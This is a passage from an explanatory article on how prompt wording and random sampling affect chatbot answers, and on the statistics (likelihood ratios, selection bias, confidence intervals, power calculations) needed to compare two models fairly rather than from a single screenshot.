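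Some of the most consistent models were among the least accurate. Four of the 34 had identical scores on all six benchmarks, averaging 24%, which is what a model that always picks the same option would get. Accuracy and consistency rose together among models with more than about 15 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79), but the correlation among smaller models was −0.51. So getting the same answer to five phrasings of a question is reassuring if the model is strong, but may mean nothing if it is very weak.

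### Do the same models stay ahead?

People who post a comparison of two chatbots care more about which is better than about exact scores. Lunardi and colleagues found that the ranking of their 34 models barely changed with the wording. They compared the rankings on the original and paraphrased questions using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, and it was above 0.9 on every benchmark. However, their models ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy. Only a very large wording effect could put a model from the bottom of that range ahead of one from the top, whereas people usually compare chatbots of similar quality.

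In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) checked rankings of ten current models on an open-ended task, describing a creature on an alien planet. Three judge models counted how many of ten features, such as the creature's symmetry or way of moving, differed in kind from those of typical Earth animals. The average count, from 0 to 10, measures novelty rather than correctness.

The researchers wrote five rewordings of the baseline prompt, such as "Describe, in detail, a creature that lives on another planet", and collected ten answers per model for each. They compared the six rankings of the models in pairs with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders. The correlations for the 15 pairs ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Before the test, they had decided to call a pair stable if its correlation was at least 0.9 and the models' scores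 differed by no more than 1 point on average. Only one pair met both conditions.

| Wording | Ministral 3 14B | Mistral Large 4 | Qwen3.8 27B | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.88 | 5.16 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 3.07 | 2.16 |
| "Picture an organism" | 8.83 | 7.40 | 7.63 | 6.57 | 4.10 | 3.43 |
| "Describe a creature" | 6.90 | 6.27 | 4.40 | 3.80 | 2.53 | 2.00 |
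| "Living being that evolved" | 7.17 | 7.67 | 7.03 | 4.50 | 5.07 | 2.27 |
| "Think of a creature" | 6.50 | 7.97 | 3.90 | 3.97 | 2.13 | 2.97 |
| "Envision a creature" | 6.50 | 5.27 | 3.47 | 3.93 | 4.27 | 1.80 |

The top and bottom of the ranking were fairly stable. Of the ten models, Ministral 3 14B came first under four of the six wordings, and GPT-6 Luna came last under five. The middle changed much more. Qwen3.8 27B, for example, was third under one wording and ninth under another. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra under four wordings and lower under two, so two honest testers using different wordings could easily have reached opposite conclusions about which is more inventive.

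Part of this movement is sampling noise, as Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen point out, because each reworded score is an average of only ten answers. The variation in answers to the baseline prompt suggests that the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of about 0.6 points. Astra's two leads, of 0.57 and 0.34 points, are no larger than that, while Claude's lead under "Picture an organism" is 2.47. Noise of this size would make a model's scores differ by about 0.6 points on average between two runs of the same prompt, but the median difference between wordings was 1.21. Wording therefore seems to matter, though it probably accounts for less of the reshuffling than the table suggests.

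### How much of the effect comes from rigid scoring?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies comes from how researchers scored answers. Many tests look for an exact phrase, or compare the probabilities a model gives to the option letters without reading a full reply. Either method can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. For example, a program that searches for "01:15" would reject "a quarter past one in the morning". If a new prompt changes the style of the model's answers, the score can fall sharply even though the model is right as often as before.

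One study tested 7 models on 6 benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. A template is the text around a question, such as the instruction and the option labels. The researchers scored the answers with the usual rigid methods and also with a judge model that compared each answer's meaning with that of the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point, and the average rank correlation between templates for four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the automatic scoring already recognized equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 under both methods. These results are strong evidence that rigid scoring exaggerated the effect of wording.

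The result matters for the study by Lunardi and colleagues, who took each model's answer from its single most likely next token. It matters less for the study by Faghih and colleagues, who graded the factual answers by a rubric and treated equivalent numbers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same.

The large swings under rigid scoring mostly don't matter to someone who reads the answers, because a reader recognizes a correct answer in any form. To measure what such a reader would see, Hua and colleagues also had people judge one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under all 12 templates.

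| Test | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness, which is fair for total scores. But on 27% of the questions, and on nearly half of the GPQA questions, at least one template produced a right answer and at least one produced a wrong answer. A person who asked one of those questions once could have gotten either, depending on the template. The templates also changed only the text around the question, while users usually reword the question too.

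The studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Averages over hundreds of questions are fairly stable when the scoring is good, but the result on a particular question often depends on the wording, so a single question is a less stable basis for judging a model.

### From words to probabilities

A model turns a prompt into numbers, which each layer of the network transforms in turn. The result at each layer is called a hidden state, and the last one determines the probabilities of the next token. If two prompts with the same meaning led to the same hidden state, the model would respond to them in the same way.

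Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured the distance between the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning. The language models mostly moved these hidden states further apart as the layers went on, whereas image classifiers tend to pull pictures of the same kind of object together. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, the distance between two such prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last.

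They link this distance to the output with an inequality. When the two hidden states are close, the difference between the logarithms of a token's probability under the two prompts can be no larger than

sensitivity × distance,

where sensitivity means how steeply the logarithm of the probability changes as the hidden state changes. Suppose the model gives 01:15 a probability of 0.60 under one prompt. If the product is 0.1, the probability under the other prompt must be between 0.54 and 0.66. If the product is 3, it could be as low as 0.03. Sensitivity fell in the later layers, but distance grew faster, so the limit became looser towards the end of the network.

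A loose limit allows large changes in probability without causing them, so the inequality can't explain a particular wrong answer. The inequality is also an approximation for small distances, and the measured distances were not small. Two further findings support the account. Within each model family, versions with a higher limit also tended to score worse on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. When Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to be the same at a chosen layer, the sensitivity fell. This drop is expected almost by construction, but it confirms that the distance matters.

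Typing errors changed the models' hidden states more than stray spaces, capitals or punctuation did, and replacing up to three words with synonyms changed them least. Liu and Chu attribute this to how models split text into tokens. A misspelled word often breaks into different pieces, while a synonym leaves the rest of the sentence intact. All of their models had 4 billion parameters or fewer and several were years old, so it is unclear how well the pattern describes current chatbots.

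A small difference early in a response can lead to larger ones later, whether it comes from the wording of the prompt or from a random draw. For example, one wording may make the model more likely than another to do the sum before it states a time.

### When the new wording asks for something else

Some rewordings change the information in a prompt, so a different answer need not be a mistake. For example, the shortest version of the train question is "21:50 train, 3h25, arrival?" In French, "3h25" is a normal way to write the time 03:25, so a model could reasonably read it as the arrival time instead of the length of the journey. A wrong answer to this version is partly due to the ambiguous prompt. Similarly, when someone rewords a viral puzzle, such as the one about whether to walk or drive to a car wash, and gets a better answer, the rewording may have changed the information in the prompt.

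In *AlienBench*, all ten models scored higher on "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth" than on the baseline prompt, which asks for a creature. Their average score rose from 4.1 to 6.5. An organism can be a plant, a fungus or a microbe, while "creature" suggests an animal, so the models may have been responding to a broader request.

This problem is more serious in the largest of the recent studies. Xie and colleagues took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics, and had a model write ten variants of each, which made 132,000 prompts including the originals. Two variants restructured the sentences, two changed the style, two added irrelevant background, two introduced vague or conditional phrases, and two added typing errors and other noise. Qwen-plus, another Alibaba model, answered every prompt once, and a judge model scored the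 answers from 1 to 100.

Instructions with higher average scores had a smaller spread among their eleven versions. The fitted line predicts an average of about 88 when the standard deviation of an instruction's scores is 5, and about 72 when it is 20. The spread accounts for 70% of the variation in the averages. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but part of it follows from the maximum score of 100, because eleven scores that average 98 can't be far apart.

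The spread is also hard to interpret. With one answer per prompt, it mixes the effects of wording and random sampling. The judge scored all eleven answers against the original instruction, so an answer could lose points for being vague even if its prompt was vague. The judge was also told to use the whole scale and to give different scores for even subtle differences, which probably widened the gaps.

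Xie and colleagues built a program that makes prompts more specific by replacing general phrases with technical terms and adding explicit instructions. For example, "Check the inputs" might become "Validate function parameters". The new prompts aren't paraphrases, because they give the model information that the originals lacked, and they leave fewer reasonable ways to read the request. On 2,000 coding tasks, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the average rose from 77 to 83. In creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9.1 to 4.3, but the average dropped from 79 to 73.

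## How far should one contrast between two models change your mind?

When one model succeeds and another fails on the same prompt, as in the train screenshot, the likelihood ratio measures how much weight that contrast deserves. The ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying your earlier odds by the ratio gives your updated odds. For someone who thinks models A and B are equally likely to be the better one, the odds start at 1 to 1, and an observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of A moves them to 3 to 1, a 75% probability that A is better.

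### One try each

Suppose A has a pass rate of p on the prompt, B has a lower pass rate of q, and each answers once. The probability that only A passes is p(1 − q), and the probability that only B passes is q(1 − p). Their sum is the probability of seeing a contrast, and dividing p(1 − q) by that sum gives the probability that a contrast favors the better model.

| Pass rates of A and B | A alone succeeds | B alone succeeds | Any contrast | Contrast points to A |
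|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 99% |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 0.55 and 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.50 | 55% |

A screenshot of A succeeding and B failing would look the same in all three rows, but it would be much stronger evidence in the top row. If you know the two rates but not which model has which, the likelihood ratio in favor of A having the higher rate is 81 in the top row, 2.3 in the middle row and 1.2 in the bottom row.

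The size of the lead is only part of it. The chance that A succeeds alone minus the chance that B does is always p − q, so the chance that a contrast points to A is

1/2 + (p − q) / (2 × chance of any contrast).

When two models' pass rates differ by 20 points, a single contrast is stronger evidence if contrasts are rare. With pass rates of 0.98 and 0.78, a contrast occurs in only 23% of tries, but it favors the better model 93% of the time, compared with 70% for pass rates of 0.7 and 0.5. The weight of an anecdote therefore depends on how large the difference is and how stable each model's answers are, and you can't learn either from one answer per model.

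The same formula works for a wider task. Suppose A gets 80% of a large pool of questions right and B gets 75%. If their errors are unrelated, A alone is right on 20% of the questions and B alone on 15%, so 57% of contrasts on random questions favor A. If both models mostly fail on the same questions, the shares might be 7% and 2%, and 78% of contrasts would favor A.

### Models that may be equal

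The calculation so far assumes that one model is better, but two chatbots can be about equally good at a question. A reader might think there is a 50% chance that the models are equal, with a pass rate halfway between the two rates in each row, and a 25% chance each that A or B is better. This reader then sees A succeed and B fail.

| Pass rates if one is better | A is better | The models are equal | B is better |
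|---|---|---|---|
| Before the contrast | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 61% | 38% | 1% |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| 0.55 and 0.5 | 28% | 50% | 23% |

The 0.7 and 0.5 row comes from multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the observation: 0.25 × 0.35 for A, 0.5 × 0.24 for equal models and 0.25 × 0.15 for B. Dividing each product by their total, 0.245, gives the new probabilities (rounded in the table). The contrast mostly shifts probability from B to A. The probability that the models are equal falls only from 50% to 49%, because two equal models with a pass rate of 0.6 produce this result nearly as often as the average of the other two hypotheses.

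A single contrast, in which model A succeeds and model B fails, can favor "A is better" over "both models pass half the time" by at most 4 to 1. If both models have a pass rate of r, A alone succeeds with probability r(1 − r), which is largest at r = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and no hypothesis can give the observation a probability above 1. If both models had a pass rate of 0.99, the probability would be about 0.01, and a contrast would count heavily against that hypothesis. Surprise at a failure is reasonable if you have good grounds to think that both models nearly always answer correctly, but those grounds have to come from somewhere other than the screenshot.

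Comparing a system with itself shows how much results can vary when the model stays the same. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) includes two runs of the same baseline agent on 100 tasks, with the same prompts and at temperature zero. The agent succeeded on 88 tasks in the first run and 91 in the second, but nine tasks went from failure to success and six from success to failure. Someone who saw the results for only one of those 15 tasks could easily conclude that one system was better than the other, and 60% of the tasks would favor the second run.

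Harder questions can produce many more disagreements between runs of the same model. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test in which models answer multiple-choice questions with the help of a chemistry simulator, reports four runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the same 200 questions. GPT-5.1 was right every time on 42 questions, wrong every time on 40 and inconsistent on the other 118. On average, then, two of these runs disagreed on between 30% and 39% of the questions. Everyday questions probably produce fewer disagreements, since capable models answer most of them the same way each time.

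How likely two models are to be about equal depends on the pair. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found that scores on a code-writing leaderboard could not statistically separate 12 of 15 adjacent pairs of models. That doesn't make the models equal, but it suggests that putting a high probability on "about equal" is sensible for close rivals. It would be too cautious for a new flagship model against an old free one.

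For the reader in the 0.7 and 0.5 row, a rerun of the same prompt has a 27% chance of showing only A succeeding and a 22% chance of showing only B succeeding. Otherwise, both models will succeed or both will fail. A rerun is therefore nearly as likely to reverse the screenshot as to repeat it.

### Why one contrast feels like enough

Most people would expect the contrast to repeat much more often than that. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) asked psychologists at professional meetings a similar question. An experiment on 20 subjects has confirmed your theory with a statistically significant result, one that chance alone would rarely produce. If you now test 10 more subjects, how likely is a significant result in the new group alone? The median answer was 0.85, but a reasonable estimate is about 0.48. Only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between 0.40 and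 0.60.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people expect a small random sample to resemble its population about as closely as a large one does. In their example, a researcher offers infants a choice of two toys and sees four of the first five prefer the same one. Many psychologists would already be somewhat confident that the preference is real, but if infants chose at random, a split at least that uneven would occur 3 times in 8. Seeing A beat B in four of five contrasts is equally weak evidence that A is better.

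They also describe how people keep this belief when results vary. In another question, a student repeats a successful experiment with half as many animals and gets a weaker result in the same direction. The most popular advice, chosen by 30 respondents, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups, although chance could easily account for it. Someone who reruns a prompt and gets the opposite result may likewise decide that the company has changed the model. Companies do sometimes change models without announcing it, but random sampling is usually enough to explain the difference.

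The questionnaires went to convenient audiences at two meetings, and nobody paid the respondents for accuracy. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, rewarded accurate answers and still found that participants overestimated how often short runs of coin flips would be balanced between heads and tails. With large samples, participants made the opposite error and underestimated how often the split would be close to even. Someone who made both errors would trust their own single try too much and a test with a thousand questions too little.

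In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and asked again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate. They did change it when the questions seemed related. Even so, short interactions led people to overconfident conclusions about the largest models, and when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them.

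People seem to give extra weight to a model's failures on easy questions. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its success did not correlate with how hard people found a problem. Participants predicting its results nonetheless lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. This reasoning is sound for people, because someone who can't do simple sums probably can't do difficult ones either. In terms of likelihood ratios, the participants used human pass rates to weigh a model's mistake.

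In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot. All the mistakes were equally useless, but some were stranger than others, such as answering a question about car seats with advice about baby food. Beliefs about the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after the stranger mistakes, and 39% of participants who saw them then chose a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw more reasonable ones. The effect on what people do is less certain. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested the prediction that errors on easy tasks would reduce use more than errors on hard tasks. It found no such difference in how much participants would pay to use the tool, but it did find a difference in their expectations of its performance.

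People are therefore most likely to overrate examples where a chatbot gets a question wrong that any adult can answer, like the viral one about whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

### Which contrasts get posted

Suppose models A and B each have a pass rate of 0.8 on a question, and 1,000 people try it once with each model. About 640 people will see both succeed, about 40 will see both fail, about 160 will see only A succeed, and about 160 will see only B succeed.

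If everyone posts their result, readers see that the models are equal. If only those who saw A win post, readers see 160 genuine screenshots that all favor A. A reader who treats each one as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.3 would reach odds of nearly 5,000 to 1 in favor of A after ten of them, although the models are equal. The screenshots would have been just as easy to collect if A were slightly worse.

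Partial selection is enough to mislead readers. Suppose equal numbers of people saw A win and saw B win. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second post a screenshot, readers will find about 16 posts for A and 3 for B. People might post unequally because they like one company, or because a famous model's failure gets more attention.

Mathematicians have the same problem with reports of AI systems solving open research questions. Terence Tao said in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not," a line that Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They call the announced solutions a numerator without a denominator. To supply the denominator, they give every model one attempt at each of the same 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the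 four other systems solved none.

The list consists of problems that Bloom considered especially hard and interesting, so 3% isn't a success rate for Erdős problems in general. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of earlier attempts across these problems, in which the success rate was also only one or two percent. The announced proofs are still evidence that AI systems can solve such problems.

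One person can do the selecting alone, by trying twenty prompts on both models and posting a case in which A wins. If both models have a pass rate of 0.8 on every prompt, the chance of finding at least one such case is 1 − 0.84^20, or 97%. The chance is 96% if B is the better model, with a pass rate of 0.7 against 0.5 for A, and almost 100% if those rates are swapped. The likelihood ratio in favor of A being better is therefore only about 1.04, compared with 2.3 when A wins on a single unselected try.

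Choosing a contrast without regard to direction does less harm. If the tester picks at random from all the contrasts, the posted one points to the better model as often as a single unselected contrast would. But the reader can't tell how large the difference between the models is, because the post leaves out the ties and the cases that went the other way. Posting the most striking contrast makes this worse, since the gap on that prompt is probably unusually large.

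### Why a selected gap shrinks on a rerun

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give a way to measure how much a filter like this exaggerates. They consider studies that report only statistically significant results, usually those with estimates at least two standard errors from zero. Starting from a realistic guess at the true effect, they work out what would happen if the study were repeated many times. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant results that point in the wrong direction. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

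Gelman and Carlin examined a study that reported a difference of 17 percentage points in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of about 8 points. Voters rarely change their minds that much, so Gelman and Carlin assumed a true difference of 2 points, which they considered generous. Repeated studies of this design would then produce a significant result only 6% of the time. Of those results, 24% would show a difference in the wrong direction, and on average they would overstate its size by a factor of 9.7. In a well-designed study with an 80% chance of finding the effect, that factor is only 1.12.

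The same calculation applies to a screenshot comparing two models. With one try each, the observed difference in their success rates can only be zero or 100 percentage points in either direction. If people notice only contrasts, they miss the cases where the difference is zero.

| Pass rates of A and B | True difference | Contrasts that point the wrong way | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
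| 0.9 and 0.1 | 80 points | 1% | 1.25 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 20 points | 30% | 5 |
| 0.55 and 0.5 | 5 points | 45% | 20 |

This filter is much looser than a significance test. A contrast occurs half the time in the lower two rows, so one can easily turn up and be wrong.

Gelman and Carlin stress that the assumed true effect has to come from outside the study, because an estimate that passed the filter is already too large. For chatbots, the outside information could be the models' scores on similar questions. Gelman (2016), who helped invent the method, wrote that he would not typically use it because he doesn't want to summarize results by significance at all. Lakens (2025) found this surprising, given how firmly the original article recommended it. Cultural Cognition's *Do Type S and Type M errors reflect confirmation bias?* argues for likelihood ratios instead. Both approaches require an assumption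 about how large a real difference might be.

Repeated runs reduce the exaggeration but don't remove it. A more careful tester might run each of twenty prompts ten times on both models and post the prompt with the largest lead for A. Suppose the models are equal overall, with pass rates near 0.5, and the true lead varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points. Chance then adds a standard deviation of about 22 points, so real differences make up one sixth of the variance in the measured leads. The largest of the twenty measured leads will be about 46 points on average.

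*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected true advantage of the best-measured candidate over the average one as its measured advantage multiplied by the share of the variance that is real. Here that is one sixth of 46, so a rerun of the posted prompt should show a lead of about 8 points. This is regression towards the mean, in which results that stand out partly by luck tend to be less extreme the next time. A would still lead on average, but anyone who expected 46 points would probably call the rerun a failure.

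A filter that keeps only apparent improvements can still let through a change for the worse. If an update lowers an agent's true score by 2 points and the measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the update will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases it will appear to add about 1 point on average.

Formal leaderboards have the same bias on a smaller scale. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks on which two of 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, re-ranked the entries on each, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated the leaders' score was about 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller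 than 0.9 points.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each of 14 benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. The top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after. These errors are small compared with the error in a single screenshot, because even half a benchmark averages over many tasks.

### What to ask about a post

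A contrast can regain much of its weight as evidence if the poster says how many times they tried, how they chose the prompt and what happened to the failures. The table compares three posters who show the same screenshot of A beating B. It assumes that one model has a pass rate of 0.7 on every prompt and the other 0.5, and gives the likelihood ratio for A being the better model rather than B.

| What the poster did | Likelihood ratio for A |
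|---|---|
| Tried one prompt once and would have posted any result | 2.3 |
| Tried twenty prompts and posted only a win for A | 1.04 |
| Tried twenty prompts and reported 7 wins for A, 3 for B and 10 ties | 30 |

Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and the other 50%, independently, and you don't know which is which. Each prompt that only A gets right multiplies the odds that A is the better model by 2.33, and each prompt that only B gets right divides them by 2.33. Ties leave the odds unchanged. If A wins seven of 20 prompts, B wins three and ten are ties, A's surplus of four wins multiplies the odds by about 30. The evidence that the models differ at all is weaker. If both models were right in seven of the ties and wrong in three, the results favor "A is better" over "both are right 60% of the time" by only 2.3 to 1. Separating similar models therefore takes many more tries than most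 people expect.

The number of tries should include repeats of the same prompt. If two models each have a pass rate of 0.8, it takes about six attempts with both models, on average, to get one where A passes and B fails, so anyone who keeps rerunning the prompt can soon get a screenshot of either model winning.

How the poster chose the prompt matters as much. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes the informal testing that many call "vibe-testing", in which some people use tasks from their own work and some keep a set of favorite test prompts. A task that came up at work, before the user had seen any answers, is a fair sample of what that person cares about. A favorite test prompt is a less fair sample if the user kept it because a model once failed it embarrassingly. That model will probably do better on its next try, even if it hasn't changed.

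A few sentences of disclosure can tell readers how to interpret a model's samples. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the early model GPT-2, OpenAI printed impressive samples and explained that it had chosen them by hand. It added that getting a good sample took "a few tries", and that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on topics common in its training data but could do poorly on technical ones. At a 50% success rate, three tries produce at least one good sample 88% of the time, so readers could tell that the samples showed what GPT-2 did on a good try.

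If the poster doesn't answer, readers can run the prompt themselves, ideally several times on each model. They should leave the original result out of the count, for the same reason Xu and colleagues scored models on different tasks from the ones used to pick the winner. Adding the posted win for A to four new pairs of runs would give A an average lead of 20 percentage points even if the two models were equally good.

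## How many repeats of one prompt tell two models apart?

Someone who reruns the train question to check the screenshot needs only a few runs per chatbot if one nearly always passes and the other nearly always fails, but can need hundreds if the two perform similarly. The number of runs is easiest to calculate when every run uses the same prompt and settings in a fresh conversation, and each answer is either right or wrong.

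### What ten out of ten leaves open

Suppose a chatbot gets the train question right in ten runs out of ten. Its pass rate may be 1, but a chatbot with a pass rate of 0.75 would do equally well 6% of the time.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of pass rates that fit a result reasonably well. The exact version excludes a pass rate if it would produce a score at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. For ten passes out of ten, the interval runs from 0.69 to 1, because 0.69^10 is about 0.025. For zero out of ten, it runs from 0 to 0.31.

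| Share of runs that pass | Interval after 10 runs | Interval after 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.35 to 0.93 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.55 to 0.997 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.69 to 1 | 0.96 to 1 |

Ten times as many runs make the interval roughly three times narrower, since the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. A common shortcut, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n), is unreliable for small samples. If ten out of ten runs succeed, it gives an interval from 1 to 1, as if the result were certain. Zhou cites work by Bowyer and colleagues showing that intervals of this kind also fail on small benchmarks.

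If a model has no failures in n runs, a shortcut called the rule of three puts its failure rate at probably no higher than about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The rule comes from solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05 for f, the failure rate at which n clean runs would happen only 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3, and for small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n.

Thirty clean runs therefore leave room for a failure rate of 10%, and it takes 300 to bring that down to 1%. The rule is too pessimistic for very small samples. For ten runs it gives 0.30, while the exact figure is 0.26, and for five runs it gives 0.60 instead of 0.45. (The interval above reaches 0.31 for ten runs because it splits the 5% between its two ends.)

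The rule also applies in reverse, to a model that never succeeds. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, ran GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, to help find out which problems any model could solve. GPT-5 could still have a 9% pass rate on a problem it failed in all 32 runs.

Zhou ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. But the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate after five passes in five runs starts at 0.48, so that result doesn't show that the pass rate is close to 1.

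### Comparing models on a handful of runs

Fisher's exact test compares two success rates in small samples by counting the ways the successes could have been distributed. Suppose each chatbot answers the train question four times, and A is always right while B is always wrong. If both had the same pass rate, the four right answers would be equally likely to fall on any of the 70 possible sets of four runs out of eight. One of those sets gives all the right answers to A and another gives them all to B, so a split this uneven has a probability of 2/70, or 2.9%.

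This probability is the p-value. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant at the 5% level if its p-value is 0.05 or less.

| Runs per model | Ways to place the right answers | p-value of a perfect split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

The first row shows the screenshot's case, with one right answer and one wrong one. One of the two models had to be the one that got it right, so the split is no evidence that their pass rates differ. A perfect split, where one model passes every run and the other fails every run, is statistically significant only with at least four runs per model.

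These figures count a win for either model. Someone who decides beforehand to count only wins for A, perhaps to check a post in which A won, can halve them, and then three runs of each model give exactly 5%. Halving is fair only if they would have ignored an equally clean win for B.

Imperfect splits need more runs. With ten runs each, the gap has to be about five or six passes.

| A's passes out of 10 | B's highest score for a significant difference |
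|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 6 or 5 | 0 |

If A gets eight out of ten and B gets four, the difference isn't significant. The models may still differ, because small tests miss most real differences. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If A has a pass rate of 0.9 and B has 0.5, the chance that A passes all four of its runs and B fails all four is only 4%. Even with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 43%.

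### A formula for larger samples

For larger samples, a standard formula gives the number of runs per model needed to detect a difference between pass rates p and q with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

The expression in square brackets measures the noise by adding the variances of the two models. A single pass-or-fail run with pass rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. The denominator is the squared gap between the pass rates, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many runs.

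The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The measured gap varies between tests with a standard error of √([p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n), and it is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that size, the measured gap would fall short half the time. For 80% power, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed quantity exceeds a point 0.84 standard deviations below its average 80% of the time. Setting p − q equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

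| Pass rates | Runs per model | Answers to check in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 17 | 34 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 36 | 72 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 91 | 182 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 385 | 770 |
| 0.55 and 0.5 | 1,562 | 3,124 |
| 0.95 and 0.9 | 432 | 864 |

The last two rows both have a 5-point gap, but the one at the top of the scale needs far fewer runs because results are less noisy there. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* (Miller, 2010) gives a shorter formula for comparing two versions of a web page: n = 16 × variance / gap². It assumes the same variance on both sides, and the 16 is 2 × 7.85, rounded up. For 0.55 against 0.5, it gives n = 1,600.

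The formula also gives the smallest gap a test of a given size can reliably detect. With ten runs per model, a test has 80% power only for gaps of at least about 53 percentage points, such as 0.77 versus 0.24. With a hundred runs per model, it can detect a gap of about 19 points near the middle of the scale.

The tester has to choose values for p and q before knowing the true ones. Taking the gap from a screenshot or a quick first try is risky, because gaps that attract attention tend to be exaggerated, and an exaggerated gap leads to too few runs. It is safer to use the smallest gap that would change the tester's decision, such as which chatbot to pay for. If the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 wouldn't matter to them, they don't need the 197 runs per model required to detect it.

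The approximation fails when the samples are small or the pass rates are close to 0 or 1. For pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives three runs per model, but the exact test can never reach the two-sided 5% level with so few. For 0.9 and 0.5, the exact test with 17 runs per model has a power of 63%, not 80%. Adding 2/(p − q) runs per model, which is five here, raises the power to 79%. For 0.55 and 0.5, the same correction adds only 40 runs to 1,562.

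### Preferences and ratings

Many prompts, such as a request for a wedding speech, have no right answer. To compare two chatbots on one, someone can collect several speeches from each, pair them up, and pick a favorite from each pair, ideally without knowing which model wrote which. If the models are equally good, each choice is like a coin flip. If the same model wins six out of six pairs, the two-sided p-value is 0.03. Five out of five gives 0.06, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. With ten pairs, the same model must win at least nine to meet it.

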